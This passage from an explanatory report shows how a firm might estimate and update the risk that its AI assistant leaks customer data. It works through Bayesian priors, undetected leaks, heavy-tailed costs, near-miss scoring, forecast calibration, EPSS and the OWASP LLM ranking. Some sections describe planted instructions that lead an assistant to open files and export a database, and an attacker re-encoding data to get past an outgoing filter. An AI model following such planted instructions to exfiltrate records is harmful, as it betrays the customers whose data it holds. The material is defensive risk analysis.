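| Gamma(2, 1) | 1 year | 1.6 | 2.4 |
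| Gamma(20, 10) | 10 years | 1.95 | 2.05 |

Overconfident experts would have given the last of these, and the model would do little to reveal their overconfidence. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) explains that a model of this kind averages the prior and the data even when they contradict each other, and can report a narrow interval around a value that neither supports. If the firm starts from Gamma(20, 10) and then confirms ten leaks in a year in which it would have noticed every one, the posterior mean is 2.7, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 3.6. Those figures don't show that the probability of ten or more leaks under the prior was only about one in 6,600.

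The firm can catch this by calculating, before each update, how probable its count was under the prior. It can also allow for doubt about the prior from the start, for example by putting 90% of its belief in Gamma(20, 10) and 10% in the wider Gamma(2, 1). Ten leaks then raise the wider prior's share to 72% and the mean to about 5.1. *From priors to performance* describes a similar mixture, with a vague prior as one component, for borrowing from old data.

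A more cautious approach is to use only the parts of the prior that the firm can defend. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that conclusions from few or no failures depend heavily on the rest of the prior. It recommends conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind the winter and summer example, which picks the least favourable prior that fits the stated beliefs. Suppose the firm trusts only the experts' 59% chance that the leak rate is 2 a year or less, and wants to claim that the rate is no higher than 5. The least favourable prior puts 59% of belief at exactly 2 and the rest just above 5. After the six quiet months, the firm can be at least 76% confident in its claim, whereas the full Gamma(2, 1) prior would make it 99% confident. The difference comes from the experts' opinion about high leak rates, which they have probably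 never seen.

### When nobody knows the detection rate

The firm's assumption that it notices half of all leaks is a guess. As Stoner and colleagues point out, a high true rate with poor detection produces the same counts as a low true rate with good detection. More years of data do not help tell the two apart. After five years with five noticed leaks, the firm's mean estimate would be 1.3 a year if it notices 90% of leaks, 2.0 if it notices half, and 3.1 if it notices a quarter.

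*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) cites a proof that some standard vague priors on the incident rate and the detection rate give an infinite expected incident rate, because they put too much probability on detection rates close to zero. Both studies therefore use outside information. Separate studies had estimated that Brazil's health system detected between 84% and 91% of tuberculosis cases in each of three years.

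The firm's prior on the leak rate keeps its estimate finite. If the firm considered every detection rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, six months without a detected leak would lower the mean leak rate to 1.67 instead of 1.6. Its average estimate of its detection rate would also fall, from 50% to 43%, because a firm that is bad at noticing leaks is more likely to go six months without detecting one.

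Logs omit undetected attacks, so they can't be used to count them. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of a security control that detects 70% of attacks and misses the other 30%. An estimate of its effectiveness based on its logs drifts towards 100%. Shaffer and Voicu start with a survey of experts and add the results of staged attacks, where the tester knows the total number. Their published curves use illustrative inputs, so they show how the bias arises but don't measure it in a real organisation.

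The firm could stage ten harmless leaks of fake records and count how many its staff detect. If they detect five, and the firm had no earlier estimate of the detection rate, the 90% interval for that rate is about 27% to 73%. Across that range, the mean leak rate after six months with no detected leaks is about 1.5 to 1.8. As with planted test attacks, real leaks may be harder to detect than staged ones.

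Real leaks provide some evidence too, if the firm records every report of each one. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses the first report to establish that an incident exists, and the rate of later reports of the same incident to estimate how readily people report such incidents. If known leaks receive two further reports a year on average while they stay open, a similar leak open for six months has a 37% chance of going unreported.

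The details of each incident also matter. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a car's safety software failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that even an assessor who tries to interpret such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log that records only that an incident occurred would leave the firm similarly unsure which failures to count as leaks, so the log should also record what got out, by what route and how someone found out.

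## Updating impact and carrying evidence through a whole risk model

The firm learns about the cost of leaks more slowly than about their rate. Six months without a leak are some evidence that leaks are rare, but no evidence of what a leak costs. Each leak gives the firm only one cost figure, which may keep growing for years as lawsuits and fines arrive. That figure is also a poor guide to the mean, because under the firm's cost distribution, 71% of leaks cost less than the mean and the most expensive 5% account for about 30% of the total cost.

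### What one leak changes

The firm's lognormal distribution has a median of about $316,000 and a mean of about $590,000. To update it, the firm has to split its spread in two, because leaks differ from one another and the experts are also unsure where the median lies. Suppose that, in natural logarithms, individual leaks vary around the median with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the uncertainty about the median has a standard deviation of 0.5. The squares add up to 1.25, and

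mean = median × e^(1.25 ÷ 2),

which gives the $590,000.

Evidence reduces only the uncertainty about the median. Each side counts in proportion to its precision, so one new cost moves the logarithm of the median by

0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1.0²) = 0.2,

or a fifth of the way towards the logarithm of that cost. If the firm sees one leak and it costs $100,000, the median falls to about $251,000 and the mean to about $460,000.

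The same leak raised the estimated rate from 1.6 to 2.4 a year under the gamma-Poisson update. Expected annual loss therefore rose from 1.6 × $590,000, or about $0.95 million, to 2.4 × $460,000, or about $1.1 million. Although the leak cost less than a third of the old median, it raised the expected loss because the rate rose by half and the average cost fell by less than a quarter. The expected loss would have fallen only if the leak had cost less than about $47,000.

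The experts' opinion about the median counts as much as four observed leaks. The firm would have to observe 12 leaks to halve the uncertainty, which would take ten years if 2.4 leaks occur a year and it notices half of them.

The $100,000 may also be only what the firm has paid so far. In that case, the firm knows only that the leak will cost at least $100,000, which is true of about 85% of leaks, so the mean should rise slightly, to about $620,000. An analyst who entered the unfinished bill as the final cost would wrongly cut the estimate by more than a fifth.

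The cost data also cover only leaks that somebody noticed. A leak of 300 records is much more likely to include a decoy than a leak of one, so noticed leaks are probably larger than the rest, which would make their average cost too high an estimate for leaks in general.

### Why small losses say little about the largest

After the $100,000 leak, the firm's model lowered the chance that a given leak would cost more than $10 million from about one in 1,000 to about one in 2,600. A low-cost leak provides little evidence about catastrophic ones. The estimate fell because the model assumes that one curve describes both, so anything that lowers its estimate of typical losses also lowers the chance it gives to extreme ones.

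Recorded cyber losses are far more skewed than the firm's curve. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that the mean loss was about 160 times the median and higher than 90% of losses. About 5% of losses exceeded $10 million, and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. The firm's mean is only 1.9 times its median. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the paper's database mixes companies and incidents of every kind, while the firm is describing one threat to one assistant. But for malicious data breaches alone, *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found a mean about 47 times the median.

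Some researchers think that the losses have no finite average at all. They describe large losses with a Pareto curve, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x, given that it exceeds some threshold u, is

(x ÷ u)^(−α).

A smaller α means a heavier tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains that when α is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite but the mean is finite. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite too. The average of past losses then never converges, because eventually a new loss is large enough to move it.

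No firm can lose an infinite amount, so the true average loss is finite, but it may depend mainly on the largest possible loss. Suppose losses above $1 million follow a Pareto curve with α = 0.7. These losses average about $2.9 million if no loss can exceed $10 million, and about $7.2 million if the limit is $100 million. A few years of ordinary leaks would look the same in both cases. Even large datasets may not settle the shape of the tail. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a lognormal tail and a Pareto tail with an upper limit fitted the number of records exposed in hacks equally well.

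A partial remedy from extreme value theory is to fit a separate curve to losses above a high threshold, so that a run of $100,000 leaks cannot change the estimate for $10 million ones. But the firm has no losses above the threshold, so it has to use other firms' data. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) counted 66 insurance claims of at least $5 million among 8,936 from businesses with revenue below $2 billion, or 0.7%. Among larger businesses, it counted 56 of 235, or 24%. If the firm used data from the wrong group, its estimate of the share of losses that reach $5 million would be off by a factor of about 30.

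Borrowed loss figures also go out of date. Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) found that the median loss had grown 15-fold since 2008, to almost $3 million, while the biggest system intrusions had come to cost much less. In a separate analysis, Cyentia found a 37% chance that its single-figure estimate of a loss was wrong by a factor of ten or more. Cyentia therefore reports at least the median and a high percentile, such as the 95th. For the firm's next leak, the median and 95th percentile are about $250,000 and $1.5 million.

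### Permissions as a source of impact

The largest possible loss depends on what the assistant can reach, which can change without any incident. Suppose the assistant can read the records of 200,000 customers, and each exposed record costs the firm $50. The largest possible loss from those records is $10 million. If somebody connects the assistant to a sister company's database with 1.8 million more customers, it rises to $100 million. Every past leak happened under the old limit, so the loss history doesn't reflect the new one.

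Smaller changes matter too. If the assistant gains access to payment details and the firm thinks this doubles the cost of a leak, the mean cost rises from $460,000 to about $920,000, and the expected annual loss from $1.1 million to $2.2 million. If the firm is unsure of the doubling and gives the multiplier a 90% interval of 0.9 to 4.6, the mean cost rises further, to about $1.04 million, because the high multipliers raise the mean more than the low ones reduce it.

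An assistant with permission to issue refunds or delete accounts can do harm without disclosing anything, so the firm needs a separate estimate for that threat. Raising the estimated cost of a leak instead would attribute those losses to the wrong threat.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that access drives the worst losses. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest recorded cyber incidents that affected several organisations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the losses. These were extreme cases, and the study does not establish how much a given permission adds to an ordinary leak. It recommends asking what access and data each partner has, as well as whether the partner is secure. The same advice applies to an AI assistant with a login, which is in much the same position as a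 trusted supplier.

The firm can therefore treat an inventory of permissions as monitoring data and collect it on a schedule, as it does with alerts. For each tool and data source, the inventory should record how many records the assistant can reach in one conversation, whether it can write, send or pay, whether a person must approve, and when any of this last changed. It should also record which permissions the assistant has used. An unused permission produces no alerts but can raise the maximum loss, and the firm can usually remove it with little effort.

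An inventory is more reliable than most signals because it does not depend on catching an attacker, but it can still be wrong. If the assistant can run a script under an administrator's account, it has the administrator's access even if the list doesn't show it. Somebody should therefore test the list by asking the assistant to do things it supposedly cannot do.

### Scoring near misses

Severe leaks may be too rare to count, but events that could have become severe leaks are more common. The nuclear industry faces the same problem with severe accidents. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, to study events that could have become severe accidents. The programme was meant to measure risk across all operating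 US plants, not to grade individual ones.

The programme scores each event by how close it came to damaging a reactor's core. As NRC (1999) describes the method, analysts map the failures that occurred onto the accident sequences in a risk model of the plant, then calculate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

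In July 2024, for instance, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply and shut down automatically. The emergency generators started, and the event scored four in a million. The length of a fault also matters. A cooling system at the Hatch plant was down for about four hours, which analysts judged too short to matter much. A faulty emergency generator at Susquehanna counted as a precursor at both of the plant's reactors after a 96-day exposure.

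According to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, analysts examined 24 of them as possible precursors, and nine passed the threshold. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. Over ten years there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A few near misses therefore account for most of the risk, just as a few events account for most losses, so a simple count of near misses would be nearly useless as a measure of risk.

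The firm could score its own near misses the same way. Suppose it fears losing its entire customer database, which has never happened. In one year, planted instructions made the assistant open files it had no reason to open in 96 sessions. In 90 of these it opened a few files, and the firm's risk model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that such a session would have ended in the loss of everything. In five it opened hundreds, and the chance was 1 in 1,000. In the last, the assistant began exporting the whole database and only the outgoing filter stopped it. That filter misses one export in ten. The expected number of such disasters a year is

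90 × 0.00001 + 5 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.106,

or one every nine years or so. A single session supplies 94% of that figure. One such session in a year is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 4.7 a year, so the estimate is very rough, but the firm had no observations at all to go on before.

The comparison with reactors fails where attackers adapt. Unlike a valve, an attacker whose export was blocked can encode the data differently and try again. The score of 0.1 is right for a single attempt, so it is far too low for a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

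The NRC also has decades of reports from many plants and detailed models of how reactors fail. The firm has one assistant, whose underlying model may change next month, and the firm's conditional probabilities are largely guesses. Scoring works better for faults that nobody caused on purpose. Suppose the outgoing filter normally stops nine out of ten would-be leaks, and an update switches it off for three days. The leak rate rises from 2.4 to 24 a year for those three days, which adds about 0.18 expected leaks. The firm can include that figure in its risk estimate even if nothing got out, but the figure is too low if attackers noticed the gap.

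### Linking the parts in a Bayesian network

So far the firm has updated its rate and its costs separately. A Bayesian network connects them, so evidence about one part of a model also changes the estimates for the others. In a January 2026 paper for the Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Jackson and colleagues proposed using such networks to set risk thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

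Each node in a network is a variable with possible states, such as "the filter is on" and "the filter is off". Arrows run from a node to those it influences. A node with no incoming arrows needs only a starting probability for each state. Every other node needs a table of conditional probabilities, which gives the chance of each state for every combination of states in the nodes with arrows into it. When an analyst sets a node to its observed state, the software uses Bayes' rule to update probabilities throughout the network, including backwards from effects to causes.

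Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study. Their illustrative network links variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering to a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email. They also collect evidence that could inform the nodes. In one experiment they cite, an automated AI system that researched its targets got 54% of them to click, about as many as human experts did. Ordinary phishing got 12%.

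A small invented network using those two click rates shows how evidence about one variable changes the estimates for others. Suppose attackers use AI for 30% of phishing messages, and the firm's filter stops 50% of those and 80% of the rest.

| What the firm knows | Chance that AI wrote the message | Chance that the employee clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sent a phishing message | 30% | 10% |
| It also reached the inbox | 52% | 34% |
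| The employee also clicked | 83% | already happened |
| The filter was in fact switched off | 66% | already happened |

Delivery is evidence that AI wrote the message because the filter is worse at stopping AI-written messages. When the firm discovers that the filter was off, that explains the delivery, and the probability that AI wrote the message falls back. Someone reasoning informally could easily miss this drop, since the firm has learned nothing new about the message itself.

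A network can also connect likelihood with impact. The firm has been multiplying 2.4 leaks a year by $460,000 per leak as if the two were unrelated, but an assistant that is easy to mislead may leak both more often and more at a time. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to be easy or hard to mislead. If it is easy, the firm expects 4 leaks a year at an average of $800,000 each, and if it is hard, 0.8 leaks a year at $120,000 each. The averages over the two cases are still 2.4 leaks and $460,000, but the expected annual loss is about $1.65 million instead of $1.1 million because the higher leak rate and the higher cost per leak occur in the same case.

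If the firm still notices only half of all leaks, noticing one in the next six months raises the probability that the assistant is easy to mislead from 50% to 69%. Expected annual loss rises to about $2.2 million, even before anyone has worked out what the leak cost.

Filling in the tables is the hard part. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving each expert's opinion a weight equal to the size of an imagined dataset, much as the firm's prior for leaks stands for an imagined log. But they found no standard method for turning the results of AI evaluations into probabilities. For example, a model that solves 60% of hacking puzzles does not necessarily have a 60% chance of breaking into a company. They also warn that security companies, whose reports are a major source of baselines, may exaggerate threats such as phishing to create demand for their products.

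Nodes that allow only success or failure also leave out partial successes, and a network goes out of date unless somebody keeps revising its arrows as well as its numbers. Networks are hard to check because nobody has a dataset of intolerable AI risks to test them against. Jackson and colleagues suggest several checks, including whether a network would have predicted later incidents from the data available beforehand. Their phishing network is an illustration and has not passed such a test.

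They are less convincing when they contrast networks with Monte Carlo simulation on the grounds that simulation typically needs established historical data. The SaferAI scenarios used both together, with expert judgement where data were missing. A network describes which quantities depend on which, and simulation is one way to calculate the result, but neither supplies missing evidence.

### Inferring risk continually from behaviour

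The phishing network changes when an analyst enters new evidence. Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY model, which treats the risks from a system's data, hardware and algorithms as hidden, would update continually and act on the result. At each step it predicts what the system will do, measures how surprising the actual behaviour was, and infers which hidden risks might explain it. It then updates its model and, if a risk rating exceeds its limit, changes the system's configuration, for example by removing a data source or requiring human approval.

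The illustrative example concerns an assistant that gives doctors information about medicines. A doctor asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant answers that no special review or monitoring is needed. CENTRY had given only a 4% chance to a confident answer of this kind with no source. It measures surprise as the negative logarithm of that probability:

−ln(0.04) ≈ 3.22.

This exceeds the limit of 2.5, so CENTRY flags the answer for investigation. It also calculates a 97.7% probability that the data component is in a high-risk state, compared with 1.1% for hardware and 3.6% for the model. Because the data rating exceeds its 30% limit, CENTRY disables a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. It then predicts that the data rating will fall to about 2%.

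The example shows that the steps fit together and that a reader can follow the arithmetic from an odd answer to a specific repair, but not that CENTRY would have found the right cause. Banerjee and Raju assumed both the distribution that produces the 97.7% and how well the repair would work. They state that the results are not observed outcomes, and the example does not establish that the original answer was wrong.

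Even the assumed benefit is hard to judge, because Banerjee and Raju do not give the predicted chance of a confident, unsourced answer after the incident without the repair. They give 4% before the incident and 3.9% after the repair.

The paper's guarantees depend on conditions that are hard to check when breaches are rare. One theorem guarantees, with a chosen probability, that all three risks will stay within their limits over a given number of steps. It requires that CENTRY's estimated breach probabilities be accurate to within a known error, and that some available action can always keep those estimates low enough. Suppose the firm wants 95% confidence over 100 steps. Dividing the permitted 5% equally among three risks and 100 steps allows each risk a 1 in 6,000 chance of a breach at each step, including any error in the estimate. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would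 take about 18,000 independent observations without a breach. The true risks are hidden, so the firm would also need another way to tell whether a breach had occurred.

Other results need different assumptions. The ratings approach the true risks only if different hidden states produce distinguishable behaviour and the model describes the system well. The influence of a bad starting estimate fades only if the system's dynamics steadily bring different starting beliefs closer together. Banerjee and Raju call several of their conditions strong. Their definition of risk as expected harm also assumes that the expectation is finite, which researchers who study heavy-tailed losses dispute.

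CENTRY assumes that risks change more slowly than the observed conversations, but a new trick can spread among attackers overnight, and careful attackers try to make each request look ordinary. Its three components also leave out external tools and the setting in which people use the system, although Banerjee and Raju allow for adding them. The firm would have to add a component for permissions, which account for much of its impact.

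Banerjee and Raju sensibly propose testing the model by damaging one component on purpose and checking that its rating rises while the others stay roughly the same. The firm could do this on a copy of its assistant with fake records, by widening the copy's permissions and planting instructions that exploit them.

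## Checking estimates against what happened

The firm has revised its estimates of the leak rate, the costs and the links between them. Each revision followed from its assumptions, but the new estimates could still be wrong. To check them, the firm has to write down forecasts that events could contradict and compare them with what happens.

### Scoring a run of forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. The firm currently estimates 2.4 leaks a year, and it notices half of them. That implies a 64% chance of at least one leak in the next six months and a 42% chance that the firm notices one. The firm should score the 42% forecast against the leaks it notices, because scoring the 64% forecast against them would make an accurate forecaster seem to overestimate the risk.

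Experts make only two such forecasts a year for one assistant, so suppose that 25 similar firms each run an assistant. The same experts estimate each assistant's chance of a confirmed leak in the next six months.

| Stated chance | Forecasts | Assistants with a confirmed leak | Share | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 2.60 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.40 |
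| All | 25 | 9 | 36% | 4.90 |

The Brier score is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Here it is 4.90 ÷ 25, or about 0.20. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25. Someone who said 36% for every assistant would score 0.23. That person would be perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding which assistant to fix first, so calibration alone is not enough. The experts did better because they could partly tell the risky assistants from the safe ones.

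The experts expected four leaks in the bottom group, and there were three. If the 80% estimate was right for all five cases, there was still a 26% chance of three leaks or fewer, so the result is only weak evidence that the experts were overconfident.

If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the score averages

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is chance variation, which no forecaster can remove. The second is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. For rare events, though, the Brier score barely penalizes a serious mistake. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, someone who says "never" will average 0.001, against 0.000999 for someone who gives the right answer. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better. CENTRY uses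 the same quantity to measure surprise. It is infinite when a forecaster gave zero probability to an event that then happened.

### What one leak can show

If the firm confirms a leak in the next six months, that alone will not show that its 42% forecast was right, because a rival forecast of 20% would also have allowed for a leak. A confirmed leak is 2.1 times as probable under the firm's forecast as under the rival's, and six months without one is 1.4 times as probable under the rival's, so either result is weak evidence. If 42% is correct, the firm would need about 18 such forecasts, or nine years, before the record typically favoured 42% over 20% by ten to one.

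One event can be much stronger evidence against an extreme forecast. If the rival had said 0.1%, the leak would have been 420 times as probable under the firm's figure. But someone who makes thousands of forecasts at 0.1% should expect a few of those events to happen, and critics who pick out only those cases will make a good forecaster look bad.

### Software flaws, where outcomes are plentiful

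Researchers can check forecasts about software flaws after 30 days rather than nine years. Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will observe exploitation activity for each published flaw in the next 30 days, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS Model*. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes EPSS as a machine-learning model with about 1,400 inputs, including published attack code and reports from threat researchers. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 flaws a month, which is ample data for scoring the forecasts.

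The fifth and current version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it covers more than 318,000 flaws and scores 0.633 on a measure that rewards ranking exploited flaws above the rest. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. This is a large improvement in ranking, but the score does not measure calibration, because halving every EPSS probability would leave the ranking and the score unchanged. Empirical Security reports that it also improved calibration but gives no figure.

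Anyone with the exploitation data could run a simple calibration test. If the scores are accurate, around 100 of 1,000 flaws scored at about 10% should show exploitation within 30 days. If the flaws were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a count below 80 or above 120.

Outsiders usually have to work with a narrower record. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested version 4 against the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. They reconstructed the scores of 38,368 flaws from 2025 as they stood 30 days after publication, then counted how many of the top 5% entered the catalogue in the following 180 days. They did the same with CVSS, the standard severity score.

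| Flaws published | Later entered the catalogue | In the top 5% by EPSS | In the top 5% by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Choosing 5% of flaws at random would have caught about two of the 40. EPSS's lead in 2025 holds however ties in severity score are broken, because even the most favorable choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS count only to nine. In early 2026, a different choice among the ties could have given CVSS anything from one to five. The early 2026 result does not show that EPSS got worse, since a method that catches 40% of such flaws would catch three or fewer of 11 about 30% of the time. Both methods missed more than half of the listed flaws in each period.

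Martinuz and Ceravolo point out that their test does not measure calibration either. EPSS forecasts exploitation within 30 days, but they counted listings over 180 days, and a listing date does not show when exploitation began. One vulnerability in their data had an EPSS score of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% three weeks later, and it entered the catalogue in March 2026, almost three months after publication. Nothing in this history contradicts the 3.5% forecast, which covered only the following 30 days.

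A dispute over the accuracy of EPSS involves a similar confusion about what it forecasts. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) refers to "known inaccurate values" in EPSS. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV*, a practitioners' guide, replies that NIST wants a score of 1 for flaws that attackers have already exploited, although EPSS estimates future exploitation. The guide is right about the definition, so a flaw that attackers used heavily three years ago and have since abandoned should have a low score.

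The firm can use EPSS for flaws in the software around its assistant, but not for planted instructions, which don't need such a flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS also doesn't account for a firm's own defences or the harm an attack would do. The firm should record which version of EPSS it used. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a tracking page for one flaw, shows the flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 came out. The new model is a more likely cause of that jump than a sudden change in attackers' plans.

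### An expert ranking against 6,639 incidents

AI incidents are much harder to score than software flaws because someone first has to classify each one. In August, OWASP, a project that publishes ranked lists of security risks, issued its 2026 list for applications built on language models. Two leaders of the list, Lambros and Wilson, had compared the experts' ranking of the candidate risks with public records of what had gone wrong.

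The dataset contained 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had usable labels. All but 342 came from databases of software vulnerabilities, and the rest came from a collection of AI harms based largely on news reports. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) independently assigned each incident to one of 20 categories or marked it as fitting none of them.

People then checked samples of the labels. Precision was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical codes AI systems use to search documents. The models often confused these weaknesses with poisoned data.

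Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts with a Bayesian model that carries uncertainty about the labels into the ranking. Its core is the same correction that the firm applied to its reviewed alerts:

true count ≈ observed count × precision ÷ detection rate.

If the models assign 100 incidents to a category with 13% precision, 13 belong there. If those 13 are half of all the incidents that belong there, the true count is 26. Low precision therefore always lowers the estimate, and only a low detection rate can raise it. Lambros and Wilson are inconsistent about this. They write that low-precision categories get large upward corrections, but also that such categories appear to have more incidents than they do, and the formula supports the second statement.

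The detection rate affects the estimates most where it is least well known. The estimates for news-based incidents assume a detection rate of about 1% in 16 of the 20 categories, where it had not been measured directly. Precision had not been measured in those categories either, and the estimates assume it averages 50%. At those values the formula multiplies a count by 50, a factor based almost entirely on assumption.

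The corrected incident ranking agreed only weakly with the experts' ranking. Lambros and Wilson measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes both chance-level agreement and a fair amount more, so the data do not establish that the two rankings disagree overall.

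The gaps between the expert and incident rankings are clearer for some individual risks. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked 12th by incidents, with a 90% interval from 4th to 18th. Misinformation ranked 13th by expert vote and second by incidents. Poisoning of an AI system's long-term memory ranked fourth by vote and 16th by incidents. Lambros and Wilson suggest that defences stop most prompt injection and that memory poisoning is too new to have left a record. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results and cannot be tested with the incident data.

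The two rankings also measure different things. Voters scored importance, which presumably includes how bad an incident would be, while the incident ranking reflects only how often each kind appears. A rare but very damaging risk should rank higher in the vote than in the incident ranking, even if both are accurate.

Lambros and Wilson still call the expert ranking robust. They cite a test in which four other classifying models had balanced accuracies of 0.69 to 0.74, compared with 0.863 for the existing labels. This supports the incident ranking but not the expert ranking, which is based on votes that relabelling incidents could not change. Three of the four models also share their names with the models that did the original labelling, and all four date from 2024 or 2025, well behind the best models of late 2026.

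The answer key for that test is also not independent of the models it is used to grade. One reviewer, the project's author, judged all 1,200 incidents, first without seeing the models' labels and then after seeing them. The reviewer's first answers differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, but the final answers differed in only 553, or 46%. The reviewer therefore adopted the models' answer in at least about 350 cases after seeing it, though some of those changes were surely corrections. Lambros and Wilson describe their findings as exploratory and want a second reviewer.

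### Why the vote counts for three-quarters

The 2026 list weights the expert vote at 0.75 and the incident data at 0.25. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose these weights because the list is a consensus product and because one noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' judgement.

The first reason is that the right weights depend on the list's purpose. If the list is meant to record what practitioners believe, the data should get no weight. If it is meant to guide spending on preventing future harm, the weights should depend on how well the vote and the data each predict that harm, which nobody has tested.

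Noise in the incident ranking is a better reason to give it less weight, but only if the ranking is noisier than the vote. When two estimates have independent errors, the best weights are inversely proportional to their variances, as in the firm's update of its costs. Weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the incident ranking would be right if the ranking had three times the vote's error variance. The vote's error is unknown. OWASP (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with developing the list, but Lambros and Wilson count only about 29 respondents in the survey that produced the vote. Those respondents had seen the previous list and presumably read about many of the incidents behind the ranking, so the two estimates' errors are unlikely to be independent.

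A single weight also ignores how much the quality of the data varies. Based on the incidents, disclosure of sensitive information ranks between about first and sixth, while some other categories could rank anywhere from sixth to 20th, so the data deserve more weight for the former. The blend adjusts for data quality only in three categories, where the researchers could not estimate the detection rate and gave the data no weight.

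Lambros and Wilson add that a quarter is enough for the data to move a risk by a tier when the gap is wide, but not enough to overturn the consensus. This describes the effect they wanted but is not evidence that the effect is correct.

OWASP's list for ordinary web applications, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), takes almost the opposite approach, with eight of its ten categories selected from test data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. The test data justify more weight because they cover more than 2.8 million applications and show what share of those tested had each weakness, whereas the AI incidents are counts with no denominator. The survey also has a clearer role in the web list, which is to add risks that testers cannot yet detect. If the AI list used the same approach, the vote could raise memory poisoning in the ranking but would count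 for less on misinformation, for which there are plenty of records.

The project could test its weights by saving both 2026 rankings and checking which better predicts the incidents of 2027. This test would be imperfect because firms that act on the list may prevent the incidents it predicted.

### What public databases cannot see

If planted instructions made the firm's assistant leak a customer's records, the leak would probably not appear in any of these databases. Vulnerability databases record software flaws, usually so that users can install a fix, not individual attacks. News-based collections contain what journalists heard about and thought worth reporting. Both mostly omit blocked attacks and incidents settled quietly.

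The databases also contain many irrelevant entries. Lambros and Wilson searched the vulnerability databases for AI-related words, and 2,394 of their labelled incidents fit none of the 20 categories. Many of these involved other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition.

Even with a perfect list of incidents, the firm could not check whether 2.4 leaks a year is high or low for a system like its own unless it also knew how many assistants are in use and for how long. Costs are no easier to check. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage.

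### When the feared event has never happened

The firm has never lost its whole customer database, so it can't check its estimate of about 0.106 such losses a year against actual losses. Waiting for them to happen would defeat the purpose of the estimate, but the firm can still test parts of the model.

Intermediate steps are the easiest to test. Most of the 0.106 depends on the assumption that the outgoing filter misses one export in ten. The firm could test this by staging 50 exports of fake records. If five got through, the 90% interval for the miss rate would be about 4% to 20%. That result would support the assumed miss rate, but it would not show that real attackers, who can adapt, get through no more often than the staged exports, or that the model includes every route to the database.

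Researchers can run trials for threats that depend on AI making attackers more capable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

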